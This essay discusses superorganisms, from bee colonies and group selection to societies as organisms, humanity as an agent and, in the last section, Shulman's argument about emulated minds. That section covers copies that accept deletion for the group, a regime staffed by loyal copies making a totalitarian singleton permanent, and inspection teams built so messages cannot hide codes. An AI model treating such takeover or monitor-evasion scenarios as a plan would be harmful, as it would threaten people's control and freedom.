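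Groups with suppressed competition fall short because an improvement may require several genes at once, carried by different members. Suppose a group would benefit from a new kind of nest that takes one member with a gene for digging and another with a gene for lining the walls. If both genes are rare, the two animals may never meet. A clonal group avoids this problem because one genotype determines what the whole group does. Okasha and Paternotte reply that a single animal may also need several mutations at once to improve, so they are inclined to treat the two kinds of group alike on this point.

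Okasha and Paternotte also show that the ranking of the two kinds depends on which genes one considers. If one considers every possible gene, equal fitness within groups makes the links hold, and being clones is not enough without it. If one considers only the genes actually present, clonal groups do better. In their example, groups contain four members of type A, four of type B, or two of each, and the mixed groups have the most offspring. Neither type spreads, because mixed groups pass on both equally. Groups can therefore keep differing in success without any evolutionary change, even if competition inside them is completely suppressed.

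The 2009 model did not include permanent classes of members, although the best-known superorganisms consist of queens and workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the model to colonies with one queen and any number of workers who never reproduce. Only the queen has offspring, so selection within the colony is impossible. All six links hold if the queen's genes determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes have some influence, the workers must be related to the queen to guarantee that differences between colonies lead to the expected changes in the workers' traits. If they were unrelated to her, a colony might thrive because of its workers' genes, but its offspring would be no more likely to inherit them.

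Gardner and Grafen acknowledge that no real species is completely free of selection within groups. They point out that the theory of adaptation in individual animals also relies on assumptions that are never exactly true, such as unbiased inheritance. They therefore accept treating a group as a maximising agent if selection within it has a negligible effect on its traits. They think this may be reasonable for some insect colonies but not for most species.

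### High cooperation and low conflict

Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, define an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate almost unanimously. Because this definition depends on how the parts interact, a field of aphids descended from one mother would not qualify if the aphids ignored one another, even though they would be a clonal group. Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, explain that an organism must have both high cooperation and very little conflict, so that adaptations of the parts do little to disrupt those of the whole.

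A group must meet both conditions to count as one organism. The malaria parasite and its human host affect each other's bodies in many ways, but each has evolved to defeat the other's defences, so they are not one organism. The aphids in the field have little conflict but also little cooperation, so they don't qualify either. Queller and Strassmann count a honeybee colony as an organism, but they exclude an animal together with its gut microbes, because the partners rarely pass to the next generation together and nothing adequately controls the conflict between them.

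This criterion, according to *Beyond society*, doesn't require an organism's parts to touch one another, develop from a single cell or even belong to the same species. Mitochondria, for example, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Queller and Strassmann call unions between unrelated partners egalitarian, because each partner must keep reproducing. In fraternal unions, which are between relatives, some members can stop reproducing entirely, as worker bees and skin cells do.

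The philosopher Samir Okasha calls the underlying idea unity of purpose. In his view, biologists can usefully treat something as an agent only if its traits have evolved to serve one overall goal, usually increasing its fitness. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he compares this to the psychological unity that lets us explain a person's conduct by beliefs and desires. His main examples of biological agents are individual organisms, because they usually have unity of purpose and groups usually don't.

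Unity of purpose requires more than some cooperative behaviour. If the workers of a colony defend the nest together but fight over who will lay the eggs, an observer can predict the defence by asking what would help the colony, but can't predict the fighting that way. Queller and Strassmann treat this as a matter of degree, since they require very little conflict rather than none. That seems right for a concept meant to include ordinary animals, which also have internal conflicts. But it leaves the boundary vague, so two biologists could agree on every fact about a colony and still disagree about whether it is an organism.

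### Bottlenecks and cancer

Most animals begin life as a single fertilised cell. This single-cell bottleneck makes the cells of the body genetically identical, apart from new mutations. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the body's eggs or sperm carry its genes. In the evolutionary sense, the skin cell therefore has the same interests as every other cell in the body.

The bottleneck also exposes selfish mutations. A mutation that makes a cell take nutrients from its neighbours normally dies with the animal if it arises in the skin. If it reaches an egg or a sperm, the offspring may carry it in every cell, so the selfish cells have only each other to exploit. A body formed by unrelated cells coming together would not have this protection. Some slime moulds, for example, live as separate cells until food runs out and then gather into a stalk topped with spores. The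 stalk cells die, so a strain can gain by contributing less than its share to the stalk.

*Multicellularity in animals* compares the bottleneck with strict monogamy in insects. Colonies with sterile workers evolved only where a queen mated with a single male. Her daughters are then, on average, as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring (one half in each case). Siblings' interests coincide less than those of cells, because siblings still differ genetically, but raising a sibling passes on as many copies of a gene, on average, as raising an offspring.

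Cancer shows how the protection can fail after a body has begun to grow. Each round of cell division can introduce mutations, so the cells do not stay identical. If a mutant line leaves 10 per cent more descendants per round than its neighbours, it grows nearly 14,000-fold relative to them in 100 rounds. Selection among the cells favours the mutant line even though the tumour may kill the animal and die with it.

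Selection between animals favours defences against cancer, such as genes that make damaged cells destroy themselves. But preventing cancer after an animal has finished raising young adds little to its reproductive success, so selection only weakly favours keeping these defences effective in old age. Most cancers die with the animal, but a few can spread to others. A facial tumour in Tasmanian devils spreads when the animals bite one another, so its cells can outlive the animal in which they arose.

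Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, discuss the paradox of the organism, which is that animals seem to act as coherent wholes although selfish genes and cancer cells can undermine them from within. The paradox is less troubling if unity is a matter of degree. A mouse with a small tumour still runs from a cat, and we can still predict this by asking what would keep the mouse alive. Such predictions become less reliable as the tumour takes over more of what the body does.

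### Fair meiosis and selfish genes

Genes can compete even within a body whose cells are genetically identical. Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, but put only one in each egg or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both copies an equal chance of being passed on. A gene can then leave more copies only by helping the animal reproduce, which benefits the other copy equally. Biologists call this fair meiosis, and Gardner and Grafen give it as an example of suppressed competition.

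A gene can spread while harming every animal that carries it, if it passes to more than the usual half of their offspring. House mice, for example, can carry a group of linked genes, the t haplotype, that disables sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy can pass it to 90 per cent or more of his offspring. Suppose such a male would normally have ten young. A gene with the usual 50 per cent chance of being inherited would reach five of them on average. At 90 per cent, the t haplotype would reach more than five even if it reduced his young to six.

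Male mice with two copies of the t haplotype are typically sterile, so a small isolated group can die out if the haplotype becomes too common. Sober and Wilson's *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011) reports that Williams considered this the only well-documented case of group selection in nature. The t haplotype gains when genes compete inside a male but loses when mice or groups of mice compete. Price's equation can represent all three levels by applying the same split again inside each individual.

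A rule that prevents one conflict can create another. Animals and plants usually inherit mitochondria from only one parent, so mitochondria from two parents do not compete inside the same cell. Queller and Strassmann list this as a control on conflict. But when only mothers pass mitochondria on, producing sons or pollen does not help mitochondrial genes spread. In many plants that produce both seeds and pollen, some mitochondrial genes stop pollen production, and genes in the cell nucleus have evolved to restore it.

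### Worker policing in honeybees

A honeybee colony's members differ genetically far more than the cells of a body do, partly because the queen mates with ten or more males. Her workers are all female and can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Workers can therefore reproduce in a way that harms the colony.

Relatedness explains why they rarely succeed. A male bee has only one set of genes, which comes from his mother. The table shows the chance that a male shares a given gene with a worker because he inherited it from her or because both inherited it from the same recent ancestor.

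| Male | Relatedness to the worker |
|---|---|
| Her own son | 0.5 |
| Son of a sister with the same father | 0.375 |
| The queen's son (her brother) | 0.25 |
| Son of a sister with a different father | 0.125 |

A worker passes half her genes to a son, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. Her relatedness to a brother is 0.25, because half her genes came from the queen, who passes each of them to a given son half the time. Two workers with the same father share all the genes they got from him, because he had only one set to give, and half of those they got from the queen. Their relatedness is therefore 0.75, and each worker's relatedness to the other's son is half that, or 0.375. If the sisters have different fathers, their relatedness to each other falls to 0.25.

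If the queen has mated with ten males who fathered equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.1 × 0.375 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.15. Her relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. She would gain most genetically from raising her own sons, but she gains more from brothers than from nephews. Selection can therefore favour workers who eat one another's eggs and spare the queen's. Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported in 1989 that honeybee workers do this, and nearly all the males in a normal colony are sons of the queen.

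The same calculation gives a different answer if the queen has mated only once. All the workers are then full sisters, so a worker is more closely related to her nephews (0.375) than to her brothers (0.25), and relatedness alone gives her no reason to destroy other workers' eggs. If the queen has mated with two equally successful males, a worker is on average as closely related to her nephews as to her brothers. Policing based on relatedness therefore becomes worthwhile when the queen mates with more than two males, which also makes her workers less closely related to each other.

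Policing leaves workers with different interests but stops them from acting on those differences, whereas a bottleneck removes most of the differences at the start. In the terms for human groups, policing can produce unity without much fidelity. Each worker would still gain from having a son in place of a brother, but she has little reason to lay an egg that another worker will soon eat.

This unity depends on circumstances. If a colony loses its queen and cannot raise another, policing breaks down and many workers lay eggs before the colony dies. Some workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, can produce daughters without mating. Since the 1990s a clone of such workers has spread through colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. They escape policing and lay eggs instead of working, and the colonies they enter usually die, much as an animal dies of cancer. *Contextual organismality*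 criticises the criteria of Queller and Strassmann and of Gardner and Grafen for treating groups as static, and recommends studying the ecological conditions that strengthen or dissolve their unity. These cases support the objection, because a well-integrated colony can become disordered within two months.

Even completely sterile workers can conflict with the queen. If she has mated only once, workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, so selection favours workers who invest three times as much of the colony's effort in raising new queens as in raising males. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters and does best with equal investment. Gardner and Grafen conclude that sterile workers do not guarantee a superorganism. Nor are they necessary for one, since a clonal group can be a superorganism even if all its members reproduce.

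### The case for multilevel selection

Sober and Wilson, a philosopher and a biologist who defend the importance of group selection, think Gardner and Grafen's standard for group adaptation is too strict. They hold that a trait is a group adaptation if it evolved mainly because it helped groups, even if some selection continued within them. If cooperation becomes almost universal because cooperative groups outbreed others, they still call it a group adaptation, even if defectors had a small advantage within each group. When selection at both levels leaves cooperators and defectors equally common, they call the result a compromise.

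Sober and Wilson also object to an asymmetry in Gardner and Grafen's account, which lets biologists treat individuals as maximising agents no matter how selection is divided between levels. Individuals appear to maximise inclusive fitness, which counts their effects on the reproduction of relatives as well as their own. Suppose every group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors, and cooperation spreads because cooperative groups have more offspring. No selection has occurred within any group, yet Gardner and Grafen would still describe cooperation as an individual adaptation. Sober and Wilson reply, following Williams, that there can be no adaptation at a level without selection at that level.

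The disagreement affects whether policing can count as a group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen hold that it cannot, because policing has to exist before the group can count as a superorganism. Honeybee workers, for example, may police because it helps their own relatives, whether or not it helps the colony. Sober and Wilson answer that group selection can operate long before there is a superorganism. If punishing cheats leaves the punisher worse off but benefits the group, groups with more punishers may spread. Punishment would then be a group adaptation that later helps to make the group an organism.

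Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, show with genetic models that selection among groups can favour costly policing. Closer relatedness generally strengthens this selection. But groups of less related members tend to have more competition to suppress, and when policing and competition affect each other, these groups can evolve more policing than groups of close relatives. Sober and Wilson therefore seem right that policing can evolve for the benefit of groups. In honeybees, the difference between workers' relatedness to their brothers and to their nephews may be enough to explain policing, so deciding whether it evolved for the group's benefit requires evidence about each species.

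Good evidence shows that selection among groups can change traits. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir bred hens by choosing whole cages that did well instead of the best individual layers, and deaths from pecking fell sharply within a few generations. The hens became better at living together, but nobody would call a cage of them one organism. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, many laboratory and field studies have found responses to group selection, but whether these produce group adaptations remains highly controversial.

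The dispute is partly about the word "adaptation", since both sides accept that their methods predict the same genetic changes. Sober and Wilson's definition works well for explaining one trait at a time. A biologist can say that bees guard the hive because guarding helped colonies, without claiming that colonies maximise anything overall. Gardner and Grafen's stricter condition is more useful for deciding whether to treat the colony as an agent, because an agent's goals must explain many different things it does. A group could have several adaptations in Sober and Wilson's sense and still lack the unity of purpose that Okasha requires.

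## How far human societies resemble organisms

Biologists count a group as one organism only if its members cooperate closely and have little conflict. Philosophers compared societies with living bodies long before anyone had such a test. In the *Republic*, Plato divided his ideal city into rulers, soldiers and craftsmen, who correspond to the reasoning, spirited and desiring parts of a person. He also thought that in the best city, everyone would share the suffering of one citizen, just as a whole person feels the pain of a hurt finger. He thought a city could reach this ideal only by radical means, such as denying its rulers and soldiers private property and families.

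Thomas Hobbes expected much less agreement. In *Leviathan* (1651), he called the state an artificial man, with the sovereign as its soul, magistrates as its joints, reward and punishment as its nerves, and civil war as its death. He argued that bees and ants can live together without a government because their common good is the same as their private good, whereas people compete for honour and often think they could govern better than their rulers. In his view, people act as one body only because they have authorised a sovereign to act for them and fear his punishments. His account of bees is less accurate than he supposed, because each honeybee worker would gain from having a son in place of a brother.

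### Spencer's social organism

In *The Social Organism* (1860), the philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that societies grow, and objected that Plato and Hobbes had described society as something people put together, like a watch. No ruler ordered Lancashire to make cotton cloth or Sheffield to make cutlery. The division of labour developed unplanned as people pursued their own welfare. By 1860 people depended on it so heavily that, in Spencer's estimate, multitudes would have died within a week if it had suddenly stopped.

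Spencer thought societies resemble organisms in four ways. They grow from small beginnings, their structure becomes more complex, their parts come to depend on one another, and the whole outlives them. He also listed four differences. A society has no definite shape, its members are scattered, they can move about, and all of them can feel. None of the similarities requires a common purpose. The cotton towns are evidence against a common purpose, since people who never thought about the division of labour can hardly have been aiming at it together.

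Spencer, in *Principles of Sociology*, later considered the objection that "society" is only a name for many individuals. He granted that a lecturer's audience is not a thing in its own right, because it disperses when the lecture ends. But he compared a nation to a house, which is a thing in its own right because its bricks and timber are connected in fixed ways. The relations among a nation's members last for generations, and a manufacturing town may make the same goods after a century, although everyone who worked there has died. This is a good reason to think that a society exists, but it doesn't show that a society has goals, since a house also exists and has none.

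### Feeling in the members

Spencer considered feeling the most important difference. In most animals only nervous tissue can feel, so he thought the other parts should serve it. In a society every member can feel, and Spencer held that the community as a whole has no consciousness. His essay in *Illustrations of Universal Progress* therefore concludes that the state exists solely for the benefit of its citizens, and that their welfare must not be sacrificed to a supposed benefit of the state. Spencer, a leading defender of the organism analogy, thus used it to support individualism.

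Spencer weakened this argument by claiming, without evidence, that labourers feel less than educated people do. If that were true, his reasoning about animal bodies would suggest that labourers should serve those who feel more.

His premise that the whole feels nothing is also open to dispute. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Most materialists would accept that an alien could be conscious even if its brain were very unlike ours, such as one spread over several detached limbs that exchanged signals. The United States also consists of separate parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself, protects itself and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel asks what materialists think it lacks, and one possible answer is integration. List tentatively argues against group consciousness using a theory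 that ties consciousness to how closely a system integrates information, which groups seem to do much less than brains.

If Schwitzgebel is right, we can no longer assume, as Spencer did, that only citizens' welfare counts. But consciousness is separate from agency, and a conscious society could still have irreconcilable desires.

### Opposite lessons about government

Spencer also believed that governments should do very little. He and his friend Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist, disagreed about this, and each chose the organs that suited his politics. Huxley argued in 1871 that the analogy counted against Spencer's view, because the brain governs the body, and an animal whose muscles each contracted independently would soon die. Spencer answered that the brain controls the limbs but mostly leaves digestion alone, so a government could command the army and leave trade alone.

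Spencer did make one claim about shared goals, that lasting laws must conform to the national will, which results from the average of individual desires. He argued that even a despot could not permanently change a people, citing how quickly the old institutions returned after Oliver Cromwell's death. But majority preferences can form a cycle, in which case there may be no single will for the laws to follow. Unpopular arrangements can also last if the people who oppose them have no power, as slavery did for centuries in many societies.

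The French sociologist Émile Durkheim saw that people can need one another without agreeing. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), he distinguished mechanical solidarity, which comes from shared beliefs, from organic solidarity, which comes from doing different jobs that depend on each other. He thought modern societies rely mainly on organic solidarity, but he denied that self-interested exchange could sustain it alone. Two people who trade today may become enemies tomorrow if their interests change. Their contract holds because they live under rules that neither negotiated and both regard as binding. Durkheim therefore thought that a society of specialists still needs some shared commitments, though these may concern only how its members treat one another.

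### Heylighen's global superorganism

Sociologists largely abandoned the organism analogy in the twentieth century, partly because it reminded people of totalitarian states. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, tried to revive it with ideas from cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves. He defines a living system as a network of processes that produces its own components. A cell rebuilds its own molecules, and people, with their tools, likewise produce more people and tools. A country qualifies only in part, because it imports goods, workers and knowledge, so Heylighen thinks only global society fully fits the definition.

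He adapts a list of functions from the systems theorist James Grier Miller and identifies what in society performs each one. Some examples follow.

| System | Function | In an animal | In a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | taking in resources | eating, breathing | mines, farms, oil wells |
| Metabolism | distribution | heart and blood vessels | roads, ships, pipelines |
| Metabolism | storage | fat | warehouses |
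| Metabolism | removing waste | kidneys, lungs | sewers, chimneys |
| Nervous system | sensing | eyes, ears | reporters, scientists, pollsters |
| Nervous system | memory | connections in the brain | libraries, schools |
| Nervous system | deciding | higher brain functions | governments, markets, voters |
| Nervous system | acting | nerves that move muscles | managers, ministers, engineers |

The metabolic functions need coordination but no shared aim, since a pipeline can carry oil for anyone who pays. Decision-making is more closely tied to goals, and society has several systems that could be compared to a brain. These systems can conflict, as when a government bans a drug but the market continues to supply it.

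Heylighen regards the market as a control system like a thermostat. When a good becomes scarce, its price rises, producers make more and the shortage shrinks, although nobody is in charge. In his account, the market's goal is to satisfy the demands of a "collective consumer". This describes the supply of a single good fairly well. But as the example of the fisherman and the baker showed, buyers' combined demands need not be those of one consistent consumer.

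Heylighen predicts that a social superorganism would give individuals more freedom, whereas many people fear it would reduce them to cells. He relies on a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in what it controls. Suppose cleaning a hospital calls for 500 different procedures. A manager who can give only 20 different orders cannot always prescribe the right procedure, so it is better to tell the cleaners which rooms to clean and let them choose the method. An outside firm that cleans many hospitals may do it better still. As people and firms become more capable, they need fewer layers of supervision, so Heylighen expects integration to flatten hierarchies and widen people's choices. He adds that common rules can also increase freedom, as when a rule about which side of the road to use lets drivers travel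 much further.

This autonomy is mainly about means, since the cleaners decide how to meet a standard of cleanliness that the hospital sets. Heylighen himself expects organisations to depend more on society to determine which services are in demand. His argument also assumes that new technology will help workers more than it helps their supervisors. A warehouse that tracks every worker's movements can enforce detailed instructions that no foreman could have enforced. If the cost of monitoring falls faster than the complexity of the work rises, integration may leave people with less autonomy.

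### Rival superorganisms

Heylighen thought it unlikely that blocs of countries would form separate, competing superorganisms. A country that cut itself off would lose goods, knowledge and new technology and fall behind, as North Korea has. A large bloc would suffer less, but small differences in growth would compound until the poorer bloc had to open up, as he thought had happened in the Cold War. He also expected global communication to make preferences more alike, because people tend to choose whatever they encounter most often. He argued that basic values are already almost universal, since every ethical system condemns murder and theft, and people everywhere value health, friendship and safety.

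In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?* (2025), Ronfeldt replies that global communication has plainly not made values converge. He argues that disagreement about which values are universal has grown as China has become more powerful, and that rival superorganisms now look more likely than they did in 2007. Ronfeldt gives no data, but some evidence supports him. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared answers to the World Values Survey from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and reported in 2024 that values had diverged overall. The gap widened most between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. Neighbouring countries became more alike, which fits a world of several blocs better than a single global culture.

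The economic argument has also become less convincing. North Korea is still isolated because its rulers care more about keeping power than about growth. Universal values would not guarantee peace either, since two states that value security equally can both want the same hill for that reason.

Groups can become more cooperative when cooperative groups outcompete others, but a global society can't become a superorganism this way because it has no rivals. Ronfeldt quotes the evolutionary theorist John Stewart, who concludes that humanity would have to unify itself deliberately. Ronfeldt objects that would-be superorganisms are already competing for influence over the whole world. That competition might make each of them more unified, but it gives them no obvious reason to adopt the same goals.

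### Interdependence without common goals

Spencer thought societies and animals were entirely alike in their division of labour. A heart stops if the lungs fail, and ironworkers stop if miners send no ore. But people can depend on each other in this way while pursuing incompatible aims. For almost three years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept selling gas to Europe through Ukrainian pipelines, and Ukraine kept collecting the transit fees.

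Heylighen also notes that people can change their specialisation, as when a miner retrains as a nurse, whereas a cell usually specialises early and for good. This makes society more flexible, but it means people keep interests apart from their present jobs.

Depending on the same society does give its members one common interest, since its collapse would hurt nearly all of them. Corning (2023), in *Superorganism*, holds that humanity is becoming a global superorganism because its members increasingly share one fate. But people who share a fate can still have conflicting goals, as people in a lifeboat do when they fight over the water. Corning himself thinks the greatest threat we face may be each other, and he calls for a new global social contract. We would hardly need such a contract if interdependence were enough to produce common goals.

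Dependence can also give some members power over others. Heylighen expects dependence to make domination harder because every organisation will need the rest, but this is true only if they need each other about equally. A country that makes most of the world's supply of an essential component can pressure other countries by threatening to withhold it.

### Reproduction, boundaries and exit

A body reproduces as a whole, but societies rarely do. Heylighen replies that reproduction isn't essential to life, since a childless aunt is plainly alive. He also suggests that Britain reproduced when its colonies became independent, much as a vine does by putting out shoots. This may show that a society is alive in his sense, but reproduction also affects whether its members share goals. A body's cells all depend on its reproduction, whereas people have their own children, who may do well even if the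 society ends. For example, families in Czechoslovakia carried on after it split into two countries in 1993.

Heylighen concedes that genes leave people ambivalent about society. He compares societies with sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can survive alone, rather than with ant colonies. He thinks culture partly compensates for this ambivalence. When most of a group follows a norm of helping others, pressure to conform discourages cheating, and groups with more helpful norms tend to do better. Unlike trade, a norm can create shared goals, because people who grow up with it may come to want what it requires.

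Biologists usually expect an organism to have a boundary. Heylighen argues that the atmosphere can serve as global society's boundary, much as a borrowed shell serves a hermit crab. He also compares police, courts and armies with an immune system, which separates insiders from outsiders by how they behave. A physical boundary can protect an interdependent system, but we can't infer the system's goals from it. To say what a society wants, we must decide whose wishes count, and borders don't settle this. Many residents of a country cannot vote there, while some citizens who left decades ago still can. The immune comparison is also dangerous, because a body loses nothing by destroying a cancer cell, but a government that treats its critics as a disease gains unity by representing its people's values less faithfully.

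Cells cannot normally leave a body and survive, but people can emigrate if another country admits them. The threat of exit can bring a group's goals closer to its members', because leaders who ask too much will lose people. Exit can also make a group more coherent without changing anyone's mind, if the dissenters leave. Heylighen expects few people or countries to drop out of global society, because they would lose security, medicine and knowledge. This shows how much they depend on global society, but if people stay because they would starve elsewhere, that does not mean they endorse its goals.

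### Several loyalties and internal conflict

A liver cell belongs to one body and a worker bee normally belongs to one colony, but a person can be a citizen of one country, work for a company based in another and belong to a worldwide church. In 1570 Pope Pius V declared Elizabeth I deposed and forbade her subjects to obey her, so English Catholics belonged to two groups whose leaders gave them contrary orders. In such conflicts, neither group can rely on its members' full support for its goals. Overlapping memberships can also hold a society together. If people of different religions belong to the same trade unions, a religious quarrel is less likely to divide the whole country.

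States use police and courts to suppress internal conflict, but like policing among honeybees, this can leave members' goals unchanged. Taxpayers who pay because they fear an audit may still prefer to keep their money. In human societies, someone must also decide what to police, and may use that power for their own benefit.

Many societies even protect some kinds of conflict. Britain has paid its Leader of the Opposition a public salary since 1937, although much of the job is criticising the government. By Queller and Strassmann's standard, a modern state may have enough cooperation to be an organism, but it has far too much conflict to count as one. It can still be an agent if its procedures produce consistent action.

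### Humanity's virtues and vices

Humanity as a whole has no government to carry out such procedures, but Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, asks whether it could still have a character of its own. He takes up the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison, in *The Precipice* (2020), of humanity with an adolescent that is gaining power but still immature. Ord suggests that we view humanity as a group agent that includes everyone who ever lives, and look for traits of the whole that help or hinder its flourishing. He calls these civilizational virtues and vices, with prudence and patience among the virtues. He allows that we could treat them either as morally fundamental or simply as a way to diagnose weaknesses.

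We can diagnose a dangerous pattern in a society without assuming that the society is a collective agent, just as foresters can say that a forest is prone to fires. Humanity's slowness to prevent climate change, which nobody wants, may be such a pattern even if no single agent is being impatient.

Sandberg defends the stronger claim that a civilization can really have virtues. He defines a civilization as a cohesive social structure that is highly coordinated across time and space and changes its surroundings in an organised way for lasting reasons. Its institutions may change, as Japan's did after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, provided it stays coherent enough to act. This definition requires so much coordination that humanity may not yet be a civilization, as Sandberg admits.

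In his account, a civilizational virtue is an acquired trait of a civilization that is good in itself or has good results. A patient civilization, for example, makes long-range plans because it understands its situation and can restrain its short-term impulses. A civilization can have a virtue that is uncommon among its members. Scientific institutions can gradually weed out errors even though individual researchers are biased, so a civilization could be good at finding the truth even if most of its members are not.

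Sandberg also argues that past civilizations had distinct characters. The classical Greeks planned their colonies in advance, Viking settlers were more opportunistic, and China expanded mainly by integrating and governing its neighbours. These contrasts suggest that large societies can have stable dispositions, but they don't show that each society had one set of goals, because a lasting pattern can also come from geography or from many people copying the same custom.

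### Fixed laws and mere noise

If general laws determined the course of history, humanity might seem to have no choices of its own. The Victorian writer Winwood Reade held in 1872 that individuals are free but the species obeys necessity. This might work as it does in a gas, where each molecule follows a complicated path but the details average out, so a few simple laws describe the pressure and temperature of the whole.

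Sandberg answers that human actions do not always average out. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that history depends partly on new ideas, and that nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. Society can resemble a fault line, where the slip of a single grain may start an earthquake. At the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, particular people and a fair amount of chance shaped international monetary rules for decades. This is a convincing reply to the claim that history follows a fixed course. But being unpredictable doesn't make a society an agent, any more than it makes an earthquake one. To show that humanity made a choice at Bretton Woods, one would have to show that the rules reflected humanity's reasons, and not only those of the governments that sent delegates.

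Sandberg argues that institutions reduce uncertainty and can coordinate people on a very large scale, as the Catholic Church did in medieval western Europe. He is answering a possible objection that history is an unpredictable sum of individual actions, with too little structure for any collective reasoning. The example shows that a large institution can act consistently for centuries. It is weaker evidence that a whole civilization can, since the Church was in conflict with kings and emperors for much of that time.

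### Whether humanity controls what it does

A civilization could produce good results without having any virtue. Sandberg doubts that markets can be virtuous, even when they make everyone richer, because the benefits come from self-interested people reaching an equilibrium, and nobody needs to consider whether the overall result is good. He acknowledges that some accounts of group virtue require only stable good behaviour, which a market might show. His stricter view seems better for judging agency. A market can regulate the supply of bread, as Heylighen says, but it cannot evaluate whether its rules are worth keeping, so people and governments have to do that from outside.

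Sandberg considers an agent fully autonomous if it controls its actions through rational reflection and its own choices. He thinks humanity currently lacks the structure for this because no institution has enough control over what independent states do together. But he sees beginnings of autonomy in agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. More autonomy would not necessarily require what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single highest authority. A person can be autonomous despite conflicting impulses, and Sandberg thinks humanity could be too if it reliably acted on its considered values. He suggests that AI systems might eventually help humanity coordinate well enough to do this.

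The Montreal Protocol is probably the best evidence that humanity can sometimes behave like an agent. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell. Scientists and governments had detected and corrected a departure from a shared goal without a world government.

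One successful treaty still covers only a small part of what humanity does. Its members have worked fairly consistently to protect the ozone layer, while preparing for war with each other and disagreeing about who should cut carbon emissions. A single agent would also need some way to weigh its aims against one another, such as deciding how much growth to give up for a safer climate. States bargain over such questions one treaty at a time, and any of them can usually refuse to sign.

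## Copied and linked minds as more unified groups

States bargain over one treaty at a time because their citizens want different things and no government can be sure what another intends. Both problems might be smaller in a group whose members were copies of one mind or could share thoughts directly. No such group of human minds exists, so the case for their unity rests mainly on argument, though existing groups of AI agents provide a little evidence.

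### Shulman's argument about emulations

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asks what would happen if emulations became cheap enough to replace human workers in almost every job. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready, for whatever reason, to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

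Shulman's argument starts from how easy software is to copy. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. An operator could save an emulation's state at its most productive moment, then start a fresh copy from that state for each hour-long task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for short tasks. For longer tasks, one copy could first learn the job, and the operator could then save its state and start many more copies from it.

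Deletion also makes large experiments practical. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. It could also alter the copies' software to imitate the effects of a drug or an operation. Most alterations would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. If a method works only because of one person's quirks, rivals cannot use it, so that person's copies keep their lead.

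Emulations that care mainly about their own survival would resist all this, but competition might drive them out. Owners would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. Suppose a computer rents for $10 a day, and a self-concerned emulation does ten jobs a day on it for $1 each. If members of a superorganism can do twelve jobs a day on the same computer, they can charge $0.84 per job and still cover the rent. At that price the self-concerned emulation earns $8.40 a day and can no longer cover its rent. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily come to dominate an unregulated market.

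The productivity gain requires a copy to stop running, but may not require erasing it. A self-concerned emulation might agree to an indefinite pause if it trusted a promise to restart it later. Storing it would cost money, and the promise might not be kept. Still, if storage were cheap, self-concerned emulations could gain part of the superorganisms' advantage.

Shulman, following the economist Robin Hanson, thinks an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks, so a country that banned mass deletion could soon fall far behind one that did not. He also imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. Self-concerned people would see a nine-in-ten chance of death as a disaster, but a superorganism could regard the losses as routine deletion, because each survivor could make nine more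 copies once there was hardware to run them. Fear of death would not deter its members, but the superorganism would still have some reasons for peace, since losing its factories and stored states would set back almost any goal.

### Uniform loyalty as a danger and a benefit

A superorganism could test one saved state exhaustively to learn its loyalties, then staff an army, bureaucracy and police force with copies of it. The police force might have one officer for every other resident. Shulman thinks a government could use this power to ban weapons of mass destruction, protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian regime permanent. Superorganisms therefore increase the danger that a singleton with terrible values takes over.

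Superorganisms reduce the danger of unrestrained competition. If some alteration made emulations more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, competitors might all have to adopt it to survive. After enough such alterations, the population might contain nothing that earlier humans or emulations would have valued. Superorganisms could agree to stop this, and Shulman describes how they might enforce the agreement.

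Suppose two states distrust each other, and each is governed by copies from its own lineage. They form joint inspection teams with copies from both. Each team works inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. Everyone on the team sees the same sensor readings and has a separate way to raise the alarm. Messages to the outside are public and too short to hide codes. Operators regularly restore the inspectors from an earlier backup, so they forget any military secrets they have seen. Operators cannot do this with human inspectors, which is one reason states hesitate to admit them.

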